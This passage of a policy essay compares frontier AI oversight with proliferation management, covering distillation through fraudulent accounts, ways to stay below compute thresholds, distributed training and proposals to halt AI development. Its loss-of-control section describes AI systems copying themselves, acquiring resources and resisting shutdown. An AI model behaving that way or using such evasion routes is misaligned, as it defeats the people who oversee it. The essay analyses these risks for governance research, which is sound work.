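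In practice the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that limits on access can help in the short run and that testing models before release could give defenders more time, which is roughly what Toner wants a short delay to do. They oppose what they call extraordinary interventions, which restrict people before any harm has occurred, burden companies rather than attackers, and bypass the normal lawmaking process. They predicted that governments that failed to invest in resilience would be driven to such measures. The export controls that shut down Fable 5 in June 2026 had all three features.

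## What falls between the two

In June 2026 the American government could force Fable 5 off the market because one company ran the model on its own servers and had to obey American law. Two months later, no government could withdraw GLM-5.3, because anyone could download it. Defenders had also had only a few months' warning, since GLM-5.3 was close to the frontier in building exploits. Frontier oversight depends on a developer that a regulator can find and instruct before a dangerous capability gets out, while proliferation management depends on having time to prepare once people know what is coming. Several kinds of model, and several ways of improving one, leave governments with too little control over developers and too little time to prepare.

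### Open weights from just behind the frontier

Developers such as Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot are much bigger than the individuals and small groups that proliferation management is meant to address, but they are not the leaders that frontier oversight was designed for. They trail the best closed models by a few months and give their models away.

Some of these models exceed compute thresholds. By the usual approximation, training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took nearly 4×10^25 operations, well above the European threshold, while DeepSeek V4-Pro fell about 3 per cent short of it. Crossing a threshold has a limited effect, however, because it creates duties only for the developer. If the European Commission ordered a company to withdraw an open-weight model, copies people had already downloaded would still work.

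Even a state that had erased every copy of a model could not prove this to its rivals. Barnett points out that the weights of the top open models come to about a terabyte, which fits on one portable drive.

The cost of running a large model limits who can use it. In April 2026 Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* guessed that an open model on the scale of Mythos might have 8 trillion parameters and need about 100 H100s, at around $10,000 a day. Far more people could download such a model than could run it. But GLM-5.3, with about 700 billion parameters, came close to Mythos Preview at building exploits. A compressed copy fits in the memory of eight H100s. At $2 an hour each, they cost $384 a day, which would deter a curious teenager but not a criminal gang.

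The best remedy would be a pre-release review accepted by every country with leading open-weight developers. A rule in one country would do much less. Lambert reported in July that the White House was discussing an executive order on open models, which would probably cover Chinese models and government use. He argued that an American ban alone would take the models away from American companies and researchers but not from criminals. He thought only a global agreement could put a ceiling on open models, and governments were not close to one.

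Lambert would rather see an American company release an equally capable open model. That would make at least one leading open-weight developer subject to American law, but it would also give attackers another model to download. He also expects Chinese developers to show some restraint, because China is wary of risk and Z.ai answers to public shareholders. But those shareholders have profited greatly from Z.ai's releases, so they may not want it to withhold one.

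### Learning from a stronger model's answers

One way to stay close to the frontier is distillation, which means training on a better model's output. Leading companies routinely do this to make cheap versions of their own models. A rival can do it too by paying for access to the better model, asking it many questions and training on the answers.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude on an industrial scale. According to the company, they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, in breach of its terms and its ban on use from China.

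That is a lot of conversation but very little compute. Suppose that each exchange ran to 2,000 tokens, and that a developer trained on all of them a model that uses 30 billion parameters for each token. At six operations per parameter per token, the training would take:

6 × (3×10^10) × (1.6×10^7 × 2,000) ≈ 6×10^21 FLOP

This is less than a thousandth of the European threshold, and the total would still be far below it if it included the compute Claude used to write the answers. Most of the compute went into Claude's own training, which Anthropic had already done. Ansari lists distillation, along with fine-tuning and splitting a training run across locations, among the ways a developer can stay below a threshold.

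Frontier oversight therefore covers the teacher model but misses the student model distilled from it. Proliferation management comes too late, because distillation shortens the time that defenders would otherwise have.

How much distillation shortens that time is disputed. In Interconnects, Lambert concedes that distillation helps open models on the main benchmarks but doubts that it helps substantially. He still thinks it is reasonable to worry that a Chinese laboratory could distil a narrow skill, such as Mythos's hacking ability, into an open model. Z.ai attributes the gains of GLM-5.3 to post-training, the stage at which a developer would use another model's answers, but that is not evidence that Z.ai did so.

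The company that sells access to the teacher model is best placed to act, because only it can see the questions. It can verify customers' identities and look for accounts that behave alike. But 16 million exchanges over 24,000 accounts is only about 670 per account, which a busy programmer could reach in a few weeks, so any single account might not look suspicious. Tighter checks would also affect honest customers.

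Anthropic has also asked for government action. Lambert calls this regulatory capture, since a ban on the accused companies' models would remove some of Anthropic's cheapest competitors and wreck the American businesses that build on them. He adds that Anthropic has published little technical evidence, and that a company with a truly dangerous capability should not offer it through an interface that anyone can query. His last point is hard to answer, because if the model could be queried through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an attacker with no interest in training anything could query it too.

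### Improvement after training

A developer may test a model, find that it falls short of some dangerous ability and release it. Six months later, other people may have got that ability out of the same weights. In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind and the rest at GovAI, call such improvements "non-model gains" because the underlying model has not advanced. They distinguish three kinds.

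Inference gain comes from using more compute each time someone uses the model. For example, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, an Alibaba model with only 4 billion parameters, performed about as well as OpenAI's much larger o3-mini on its high setting. It did so through recursive self-aggregation, in which the model writes many answers to a problem, then repeatedly combines small groups of them into better ones. DeepSeek-V3.2 also beat Gemini 3, generally the better model, on several well-known benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

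No training threshold would cover the small Qwen model. To reach 10^25 operations, a model of that size would have to train on more than 400 trillion tokens, far more text than any developer has reported using. Nor is the extra inference conspicuous. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter per token, so if it wrote a million tokens on one problem, the total would be:

2 × (4×10^9) × 10^6 = 8×10^15 FLOP

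An H100 at its peak speed could do that in eight seconds. It would take longer in practice, because chips run well below their peak when they generate text, but the bill would still be too small for any cloud company to notice.

Combining a model's answers helps when one of them contains the right idea, but it cannot supply a fact missing from all of them. The Qwen result is therefore more worrying for tasks that depend on reasoning and can be checked, such as programming, than for tasks that depend on obscure knowledge.

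Systems gain comes from what people build around a model, such as tools, detailed instructions or a team of copies that divide the work. Google's Big Sleep gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, and became the first such system to find a flaw that the software's makers did not know about. Outsiders have since built similar systems. CyberScoop's *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment on 15 open-source projects. Agents that worked separately found 21 vulnerabilities, while agents that shared information found 266, using about four times as many tokens. The agents that shared information used 27 million tokens, which would cost $2,700 even at $100 per million, although CyberScoop suggests that few people could afford such research.

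A method like this spreads more easily than a model, since others may be able to copy it from a description alone. Goemans and colleagues also expect the gains to grow as base models improve, because a capable model can use a complicated set-up that a weaker one can't.

Asset gain comes from combining a model with something its developer lacked when testing it, such as classified data, undisclosed software flaws or military hardware. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would. Few people hold such assets, so the question is mainly what governments can do with commercial models. A developer could ask a security agency to test a model with its secret material, but would learn little about what a different government could do with different secrets.

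Goemans and colleagues raise the objection that the base model still limits what a system can do, since many of the most impressive systems used a model at or near the frontier. They reply that these gains increase the number of people who can reach a dangerous level of capability, even if the leaders still have the highest level. For a fixed-capability target, that number is what matters.

### Rules for using a model

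The law barely addresses any of this. In September 2026 Ansari found that none of the European, American and British threshold regimes attached any obligation to inference. A developer whose model exceeds the European threshold does have duties that continue after release, including monitoring. But making a small model below the threshold perform like a large one creates no duties. Ansari gives the example of a capability that takes 10^26 operations to train into a model that answers at once, but only 10^24 if the model can make many attempts. The second model falls below every general threshold now in law.

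Finding the most a model could ever do is becoming impossible, so Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers start by testing what someone with given resources could get it to do in a given time. A developer might, for example, give a test team $10,000 and a month, then repeat the test when a new method appears on public leaderboards or in research papers. This is a sensible improvement for closed models, because the developer can add safeguards when the answer changes, but a developer that has released a model's weights can only report the increased risk.

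Someone also has to be responsible for what people build around a model. Goemans and colleagues suggest that a company whose product is much more capable than the model it is built on should do its own safety tests. But there are many such companies, and it is hard to tell in advance which few matter.

Rules could instead apply to a whole organisation, requiring, for instance, an extra review before it lets a model reason for much longer than usual. This would catch all kinds of improvement made within the company, but would do nothing about people who have downloaded a model. Goemans and colleagues, who work for an established company, also admit that licensing could protect such companies from competition.

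Cloud providers remain the most promising place to look for misuse of inference by people outside the leading companies. A provider could verify its customers' identities, scan a limited set of activity for signs of misuse such as pathogen development, and watch for unusual bursts of computing. Because each signal is weak alone, Goemans and colleagues suggest inspecting a customer's records only when suspicious content coincides with a burst of computing and the customer has no verified legitimate purpose. They doubt that monitoring on the necessary scale would be legal or commercially viable. Monitoring customers who rent bare chips and run their own software might also require privacy technology that is not ready.

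Ansari's analysis distinguishes the developer, the provider that runs the model, the user, and the person who modifies the model, any of whom may break the rules. The provider matters because the controls on its cloud platform can remain in place even after someone fine-tunes a model to remove its built-in safeguards. A person who runs the model at home escapes both. Barnett therefore thinks it would be far cheaper to prevent the training of a catastrophically dangerous model than to police its use, which would require monitoring every cluster of a few chips that could run it.

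Future models may make testing before release even less reliable. Goemans and colleagues discuss models that would keep learning after release, so a model that passed its tests could later become dangerous, either by accident or because a user taught it to.

### Small models for biology

A general-purpose language model needs an enormous training run partly because it has to learn about so many subjects, so a model that only learns about proteins can be tiny. Training the first version of AlphaFold, from 2018, took about 10^20 operations, which would cost about $140 at the H100 prices used earlier. AlphaFold is not a weapon, but biological design tools, which propose new proteins or genetic sequences, can also be small.

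Biden's Executive Order 14110 tried to address this with a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The rule lasted only until January 2025, as Rahman (2026) notes in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* The European, Californian and New York thresholds include no separate provision for biology.

While it was in force, the rule could not have covered a model like the first AlphaFold, which used a thousandth of the compute needed to reach the threshold. The rule also applied only to models trained mainly on biological data, so a model that learned biology as one subject among many was subject to the general threshold instead. Lowering the figure to 10^20 would have covered nearly every academic group in the field, along with students who could pay for their own training runs. At this scale, compute is of little use for telling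 dangerous models from harmless ones. General-purpose models are approaching the same problem as training costs fall. Kembery projected in 2024 that a model like Microsoft's Phi-3 would cost about $83 to train by 2029, assuming that costs kept falling a thousandfold every five years.

Proliferation management also has trouble here, because DNA screening relies on known dangerous sequences, and design tools are made to produce new sequences. Suppliers would have to predict what a sequence does as well as check what it resembles, which is much harder.

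The most promising control is probably on data. If specialised data can be worth a thousandfold increase in compute, as in the research that Goemans and colleagues cite, then unpublished measurements of what makes a pathogen more dangerous are scarcer and more valuable than the chips. The laboratories that produce such data could share it only with researchers they have checked. This would slow legitimate vaccine work and would not affect the large amount of biological data that is already public.

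Screening is still worth having. The American government's 2025 AI Action Plan requires federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that screen well, but an attacker probably wouldn't have federal funding, so the requirement wouldn't apply to them.

### Cheaper models that can hack

In an August 2026 report described by CyberScoop, the security company XBOW found that a "middle class" of cheaper models, including GLM-5.2, Grok 4.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, had become good at many of the tasks that worry policymakers. Six months earlier, such models tended to get lost in any moderately complex task. A government that has just restricted the most capable hacking model may therefore be wrong to assume that the models it left alone are safe for now.

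The clearest measurement comes from XBOW's tests, in which OpenAI's GPT-5 missed 40 per cent of the vulnerabilities and its GPT-5.5 missed 10 per cent. By August GPT-5.5 was slightly behind the frontier. XBOW sells automated security testing, so it benefits if people believe that affordable models can hack, but it also has good reason to know which models can do so.

A low price matters because an attacker can try again. If a model misses a share m of the vulnerabilities each time it looks, and its misses are independent, then after n attempts it will still have missed:

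m^n

After three attempts, GPT-5 would miss about 6 per cent (0.4^3), less than GPT-5.5 misses in one. Albert Ziegler, XBOW's head of AI, says that cheap models can overtake expensive ones this way if given more time.

The assumption of independence is too generous, because copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. Anthropic's researchers likewise found that agents often act alike where people would act differently from one another. Running a model more times won't reveal a flaw it can't recognize. Repetition helps most when a little luck can decide the result, and in hacking the attacker can at least tell when an attempt has worked.

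XBOW's results also weaken the argument that defenders have an advantage because they can read their own source code. GPT-5.5 without the code did better than GPT-5 with it, and XBOW found that interacting with a running website mattered more than reading its code. Attackers can interact with any site on the public internet.

Many of these models probably exceed the European compute threshold, but a regulator learns nothing new from that when people find better uses for them or when their price falls. Under a policy aimed at the frontier, regulators stop paying attention to these models as soon as something better appears. Yet not all of them are beyond control, because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI still run their middle-class models on servers where they can watch for abuse and block a customer.

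These companies could therefore keep testing older and cheaper models for hacking ability, measuring what a customer could achieve with a fixed budget as well as in a single attempt. They could also apply the same identity checks to those models as to their best ones. This would cost little compared with developing a new model. But anyone can download GLM-5.2, which belongs to the same class, so strict checks on the others would mostly push attackers towards it and hinder small companies that use cheap models to test their own websites.

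### Training over the internet

A regulator looking for large data centres would miss a model trained on thousands of ordinary computers in different places. Slow connections have so far made this difficult, because in normal training the chips exchange results after every step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 that way over home internet connections would take about 5,000 years.

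Researchers have found ways to train a model across several sites with less communication between them. In one method, each site trains its own copy of the model for as many as 500 steps before the sites average what they have learned. This cuts the traffic by a factor of 500. The loss of quality is small when there are few sites, but it grows as sites are added. Going from one site to eight lowers performance about as much as losing a third of the compute would, and Epoch AI estimates that 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute as a single data centre.

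The largest run of this kind, by its developers' account, produced *Covenant-72B* (2026), a model with 72 billion parameters trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. The usual approximation gives:

6 × (7.2×10^10) × (1.1×10^12) ≈ 5×10^23 FLOP

Epoch AI puts earlier runs at between 6×10^22 and 6×10^23 FLOP, so whether Covenant-72B set a compute record may depend on how compute is counted. Either way, it used about a twentieth of the European threshold and a thousandth of Grok 4's compute. *ImportAI 449* (2026) compares the model to those of 2023 or 2024.

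About 20 participants at a time trained Covenant-72B, each using eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips rather than a gaming computer. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, puts the cost at around $50 an hour per participant and remarks that almost nobody can join on those terms. Cruz works on a rival project that divides one model between many machines, so that each needs only one chip. That project began training a model with 100 billion parameters but stopped after two days and 1.1 billion tokens because of the cost. The model was larger than Covenant-72B, but the run used less than a five-hundredth of the compute.

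Pluralis-8B was trained mostly on consumer hardware. According to *Agora* (2026), from the company Pluralis Research, 330 machines joined and left over 40 days and trained the 8.6-billion-parameter model at 63 per cent of the efficiency of an H100 cluster. The run used only about 2.6×10^22 operations.

Epoch AI found that the compute used in distributed training runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training. If both trends continued, distributed training would catch up in five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that it will, because the organisers would have to recruit a vast number of chips. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have supplied about 2×10^25 operations in 100 days at its peak.

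That would be far behind the frontier but twice the European threshold. If training runs grew twentyfold a year, one 20 times the size of Covenant-72B would come about a year after it, in the spring of 2027. The law would then apply to a model that strangers had trained together, and a regulator would have to decide who its developer was. For now the developer is easy to identify, because a company organises and advertises each run.

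Barnett's proposed memory limit for unmonitored clusters would have little effect on most ordinary users, but a skilled group that wanted to hide might disguise the traffic that internet providers would look for. This problem doesn't seem urgent while such a group can download a much better model than it could train.

### Who could act

The six cases need different people to act, and in several the most worried government has no authority over those people. The table has a separate row for each kind of gain after training.

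| Case | Does a compute threshold trigger? | Is the capability already widespread? | Who could act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights from just behind the frontier | Sometimes; DeepSeek V4-Pro fell just short of Europe's | Yes, from the day of release | The developer and its home government, before release |
| Distillation | Rarely, because the extra training is small | Not at first, but it spreads at once if the new model's weights are open | The company that sells access to the stronger model |
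| Inference gain | No | As widespread as the base model | Cloud providers, except when people use their own chips |
| Systems gain | No | Yes, once someone publishes the method | Companies that build the most capable systems; developers that retest their models |
| Asset gain | No | No | The governments and laboratories that hold the assets |
| Small biological models | No, and the special American threshold ended in January 2025 | Among specialists | Laboratories with dangerous data; DNA suppliers |
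| Mid-priced commercial models | Probably for many, but not because of new hacking ability | Yes, to paying customers | The companies that run them, except where the weights are open |
| Training over the internet | Not yet; the largest run took about 5×10^23 FLOP | Yes, at the level it has reached | The organisers of each run; governments, by monitoring smaller clusters |

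## The case against separating the two problems

Overseeing the frontier and adapting to everything else means accepting that dangerous capabilities will eventually spread. Two groups of researchers do not accept this. One wants to keep such capabilities away from terrorists even after they become cheap, and the other wants governments to stop anyone from training the most dangerous models.

### Three barriers against terrorists

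In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin gas on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. The cult had limited expertise. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that a similar group with an AI model as its adviser could do far worse, especially with a pathogen, which goes on multiplying after the attack. (Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.)

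Opponents of separating the two problems would let a technology spread freely if it helps defenders more than attackers, and restrict it if it helps attackers more and the harm could be catastrophic. They would restrict help with biological weapons because cures take longer to develop than pathogens, and help with attacks on infrastructure because operators leave known flaws unrepaired for years. The United States spent heavily during the Cold War on a defence against nuclear missiles and never got one that worked. If a defence against engineered pathogens is also out of reach, the only protection is to keep the capability from attackers.

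The strategy has a barrier against each of the three ways a group can get a dangerous capability: training a model, obtaining the weights of someone else's, or misusing a model that a company runs on its own servers.

The barrier against training is control of chips, which Hendrycks and his co-authors would treat much like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence naming the chips and their buyer, buyers would have to report any resale or move, and officials would visit to check that the chips were still there. A chip could also estimate its position by timing signals from several known landmarks, and switch itself off if it had crossed a border without permission. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a one-millisecond error in the round trip shifts the estimate by 100 kilometres. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect accuracy of tens to hundreds of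 kilometres, which is enough to identify the country.

The strategy relies on security at AI companies to prevent theft and leaks, but aims only to keep out terrorist groups and stop employees who might leak a model on principle. Keeping out the best state spies could take years and would drive away the Chinese nationals who make up at least a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies. But the strategy also calls for an international ban on publishing the weights of any model with the skills of an expert virologist.

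For models that stay on a company's servers, the barrier consists of safeguards and identity checks. Filters would block requests for help with weapons, but virologists who had verified their identity could still use the model for their work. Governments would test the safeguards, because much of the relevant knowledge about weapons is secret. Developers would be presumed partly liable if someone used their model to cause mass harm.

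Each barrier depends on the others. Safeguards stop being effective once the weights are public. Keeping the weights secret helps only while a terrorist group can't afford to train an equivalent model, and chip controls are meant to keep that training out of reach. No barrier has to be perfect, as long as few attackers get past all three.

### Toner's reply and the best answer to it

Toner is open to each of these measures for some purpose. She objects to relying on them for more than a couple of years, because as costs fell, the authorities would have to watch more people every year and would still miss more of them.

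Toner's objection is strongest against chip controls. A chip that reports which country it is in can expose smuggling, but its location can't distinguish a terrorist from an ordinary user in the same city. The system would not detect a group that bought eight chips legally and never moved them. Toner thinks the same features might be more useful for verifying an agreement between the United States and China, which would cover clusters of many thousands of chips.

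Hendrycks and his co-authors give the best answer. They concede that nonproliferation is "not a permanent defense" but say that it gives governments time to build more durable ones. Suppose that vaccine factories, stockpiles and DNA screening take five years to prepare. If a developer publishes the weights of a dangerous model after five months, people are exposed for more than four and a half years. If nobody publishes the weights and a small organisation needs about three years before it can afford to train its own model, people are exposed for about two years. The barriers still fail eventually, but they cut the period of exposure by more than half.

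This answer depends most on keeping weights secret, which is the weakest of the three barriers in practice. Z.ai broke no international agreement by publishing GLM-5.3, because none exists. Hendrycks and colleagues think China could be persuaded to join one out of self-interest, much as the United States paid to secure Russia's nuclear material after the Soviet Union collapsed. A ban limited to expert virology seems realistic to ask for, since it would leave nearly all open models alone and terrorists with a contagious pathogen threaten every country. Such a ban is also much easier to defend than a permanent register of chips.

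Once both sides accept that restrictions are temporary, they disagree mainly about how much intrusion a few years' delay is worth. Toner suspects that many other advocates of nonproliferation have a different worry. When she presses them, they often turn out to fear AI systems escaping human control at least as much as they fear terrorists, but talk about terrorists because that sounds more respectable.

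### A danger that stays dangerous

Losing control of an AI system means it acts against people's wishes and they cannot stop it. It might copy itself to new servers, acquire money and computing power, and resist attempts to shut it down. Toner leaves this danger out of her argument, and she is much less hopeful that people could adapt to it. People have long experience of adapting to the misuse of tools, but none of dealing with machines more capable than themselves.

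The danger of an AI system escaping human control falls under both frontier oversight and proliferation management. It would arise first at the frontier, because only a very capable system could escape and stay free, and the leading developers will build such a system before anyone else. But the system would remain just as hard to control after those developers had built a better one, and each year more people could afford to build something similar.

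Suppose that any developer who builds such a system has a probability p of losing control of it, and that n developers build one. If their failures are independent:

chance of at least one escape = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose, for illustration, that each developer has an independent 1 per cent chance of letting a system escape. The chance of at least one escape is then about 5 per cent with five developers, 39 per cent with 50, and more than 99 per cent with 500. Good oversight of the first five does not reduce the risk from the rest. Later developers might also be less careful than the leaders, which would make the risk higher than these figures suggest.

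Pilz and colleagues, who did most to establish the separation, concede this, which is one reason they want governments to prepare research moratoria in advance. They add that if the leaders spend more effort on safety than their rivals, their advantage may shrink, which would make it harder to defend with better models. They accept that compute oversight and defences may both be inadequate. They also propose sharing weights only with vetted researchers and having the leading developers pause together if tests reveal an unacceptable danger.

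Loss of control would be less of a fixed-capability danger if someone found a reliable way to control such systems. The method could spread along with the capability, although careless developers might not use it. Well-controlled models could also help contain a badly controlled one. Separating the two problems therefore works for this danger only if research on control succeeds before the capability becomes cheap, which compute oversight can't guarantee.

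Hendrycks and colleagues rely on nonproliferation to stop an individual from deliberately releasing a dangerous AI agent. For a state that starts a runaway process of automated AI research, they rely on deterrence, in which rival states threaten to sabotage the project before it succeeds. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The threat of sabotage may deter a state with a huge, visible data centre, but it is much less useful once the same research fits into a few racks in an unknown building.

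### A model that nobody trains

Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in August 2026 that governments should keep the ability to stop a frontier model from being trained at all. Training one may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, which a government can find, but the trained model can run on a cluster of a few chips.

This conflicts with the plan to let leading developers discover dangerous capabilities first and warn everyone else. In Barnett's view, the disaster has already happened by the time a developer discovers such a capability. Ordinary training leaves copies of the weights on many chips and in many saved versions, and a developer that promised to delete them could already have extracted another copy from its own hardware.

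Barnett calls a model "catastrophically dangerous" if it could cause mass harm directly or substantially help build a model that could. The term also covers any model that someone could modify to do either. A system that automates AI research would qualify even if it were harmless in every other way.

The regime Barnett has in mind comes from the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which Barnett helped to write. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. At the H100 prices used earlier, the ban would start with runs costing about $1.4 million, and monitoring with runs costing about $14,000. The ban would cover new models the size of DeepSeek-R1, and Grok 4 took 500 times as much compute as the limit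 allows. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and a limit that is too high could be fatal.

Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move to a monitored data centre. People could keep using existing models, and inspectors would check that chips in the data centres were running them and not training new ones. The United States and China would lead the agreement and put pressure on other countries to join. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause without China would last only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by those two countries alone might last a couple of years.

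The limits on training and on unmonitored chips support each other. At 40 per cent utilisation, 16 H100s perform 6.4×10^15 operations per second, so breaking the ban with them would take:

10^24 ÷ (6.4×10^15) ≈ 1.6×10^8 seconds ≈ 5 years

This protection weakens as algorithms improve. After a hundredfold gain in efficiency, those 16 chips could train a model in 18 days that takes 10^24 operations to train today. A gain that large would take about four years if efficiency tripled each year, two years if it grew tenfold each year, and nearly ten years if it grew 1.6-fold each year, which is roughly the rate in the experiments with small models.

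Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research as well, both because of steady progress and because a single invention can save several years of effort without warning. By one estimate they cite, the transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Someone might even find a way to build AI with far less compute and without today's large neural networks.

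The proposed restrictions would cover research that makes general-purpose models more capable or makes the limits harder to enforce, but not work on narrow systems such as self-driving cars. Approved training runs would have to use methods from a list, so if inspectors found an unfamiliar method, it would be evidence of forbidden research.

### How governments could lose the option

Barnett claims only that governments should remain able to stop AI development, not that they should stop it today. The paper describes fifteen ways they could lose that ability, with a judgment of how easily each could be reversed.

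| | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of chips | Owners deceive the monitoring | Governments lose track of existing chips; governments cannot track new production | |
| The training limit | | Distributed training improves; research restrictions fail | Algorithms keep improving; new methods, including running models for longer, need much less training |
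| Dangerous models | | | Someone trains one; someone releases one; someone releases one that can survive without human help |
| Politics | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspections; states do not punish violations | Society comes to depend on AI; power shifts away from the United States and China, or they go to war | |

Most of the political failures are reversible because a government can change its mind about inspections or lobbying. But nobody can undo the discovery of a better algorithm or retrieve every downloaded copy of a model. Training a dangerous model is the most important event in Barnett's scheme, because eight of the other fourteen failures can lead directly to it and it can lead to both kinds of release.

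If the released model could survive without human help, the remaining options would be desperate. Barnett cites a report from the research organisation RAND that considers disabling electronics with electromagnetic pulses from high-altitude explosions, or shutting down the internet. Both might fail, partly because some data centres are shielded against such pulses.

Barnett finds no reliable sign that a government is about to lose the option of a halt, and so recommends acting early. The first steps are fairly cheap. Governments could require new chips to report their location, encourage small customers to rent chips instead of buying them, and make developers report what their models can do. They could also fund research on monitoring chips and start exchanging information with China. None of this would stop anyone from training a model, and most of it would also help with ordinary frontier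 oversight, so someone who opposes a halt could still support it.

Without a warning sign, a government cannot tell whether it has already lost the option, which is a problem for Barnett as well. The regime would let people keep running existing models on the assumption that none of them is catastrophically dangerous. But Barnett's definition includes models that someone could modify into dangerous ones, and developers keep finding large improvements to models after release. If an open-weight model already on people's computers meets this definition, limiting new training would not be enough.

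### Would a limit on chips slow research?

Restricting research is the most controversial part of the regime, and it might be unnecessary if a limit on chips slowed research by itself. In July 2025, Barnett's earlier study, *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, tested whether a limit would have that effect.

The study lists 36 innovations that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 used in pre-training. Where the paper that introduced an innovation gave enough detail, Barnett calculated the total number of operations in its experiments and the speed of the hardware. The experiments behind the transformer took about 4×10^19 operations on eight of Nvidia's P100 chips. One H100 could repeat them in 28 hours at 40 per cent utilisation, for about $56.

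A limit of eight H100s would still have allowed about half of the 36 innovations, and so would a limit on total operations equal to the number used to train GPT-2. Nine of the 36 needed almost no operations, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics. Testing some of these nine required many chips at once, so a limit on hardware could block them even if a limit on operations could not.

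The study could be wrong in either direction. Published papers leave out most failed experiments, and often the later work of checking that an idea succeeds in a large model. Barnett also had no data on post-training or on the secret methods of companies like OpenAI. For these reasons, research may take more compute than the study suggests. But it may also take less, because researchers with few chips would use them more carefully and look for ideas that suit small experiments.

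Compute requirements are also growing. Among experiments that used a significant number of operations, that number grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If current trends continue to 2028, the median innovation will use hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s, and a limit below that might slow research considerably. But researchers may be using more compute than they need because it is available.

More seriously, the study counts every innovation equally. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88 per cent of their estimated efficiency gains, on a logarithmic scale, to two changes: the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both helped most in large models, so a limit on chips would have reduced the benefit of the transformer even though inventing it took little compute.

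Some economic models take this further. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms increase a model's capabilities only while there is enough training compute to use them. Even a sudden leap in algorithms would then achieve little until developers had more chips. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that algorithmic progress depends on the compute available for experiments, so it slows when compute growth slows. This holds only while chips, rather than the work of human or AI researchers, limit progress.

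A strict limit on compute would therefore probably slow progress at the frontier more than Barnett's count suggests. It would do less to slow the improvements that help small models, which are the ones that would let 16 unmonitored chips catch up. Governments might manage for some years without restricting research if those improvements come at a factor of 1.6 a year, but at a factor of 10 they would need to restrict it almost at once.

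### What it would cost

Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea" and propose it reluctantly. Their best practical argument is that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can contribute to the forbidden work, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. A secret programme would also struggle to recruit well-known researchers unnoticed. But this advantage disappears if AI systems can do the research. Developers are already trying to automate it, so the restriction might have to start soon to work at all.

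Governments would also have to trust one another's reports. Each side would suspect the other of hiding chips, especially in military data centres, which neither would want foreigners to enter. Hendrycks and colleagues think that a moratorium without good verification would be "toothless", because armies want the capabilities it would forbid. Barnett answers that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of their nuclear sites despite deep distrust. That is a fair precedent for inspecting known sites, but a weaker one for proving that a country is not hiding a cluster of 17 chips or a team of researchers.

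The nuclear comparison also shows how much enforcement can require. The essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that more extraordinary interventions need stronger justification. Scher and colleagues would begin with sanctions against a country that trained forbidden models, but they leave room for stronger measures. Barnett says that military force might be necessary in extreme cases. People would also have to give up the benefits of better models, in medicine for example, and investors in new data centres would lose money.

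The agreement would also give those who run it the power to inspect the world's large clusters, keep track of researchers and decide who could train a model. Scher and colleagues accept the risk of abuse but think the alternative is worse, since one company might build a controllable superintelligence and leave perhaps one to ten people in charge of it. That comparison is less persuasive because they doubt that anyone will soon be able to control such a system. Their stronger argument is that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would justify sacrifices that would otherwise be unacceptable, though someone who puts the chance at one in ten thousand could reasonably refuse to make them.

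The powers might also last for decades. Scher and colleagues think the halt could continue that long because nobody knows how hard it will be to make superintelligence safe. They suggest ending it once researchers have reliably solved safety problems for years. At first, an executive council made up of the United States and China would govern the agreement.
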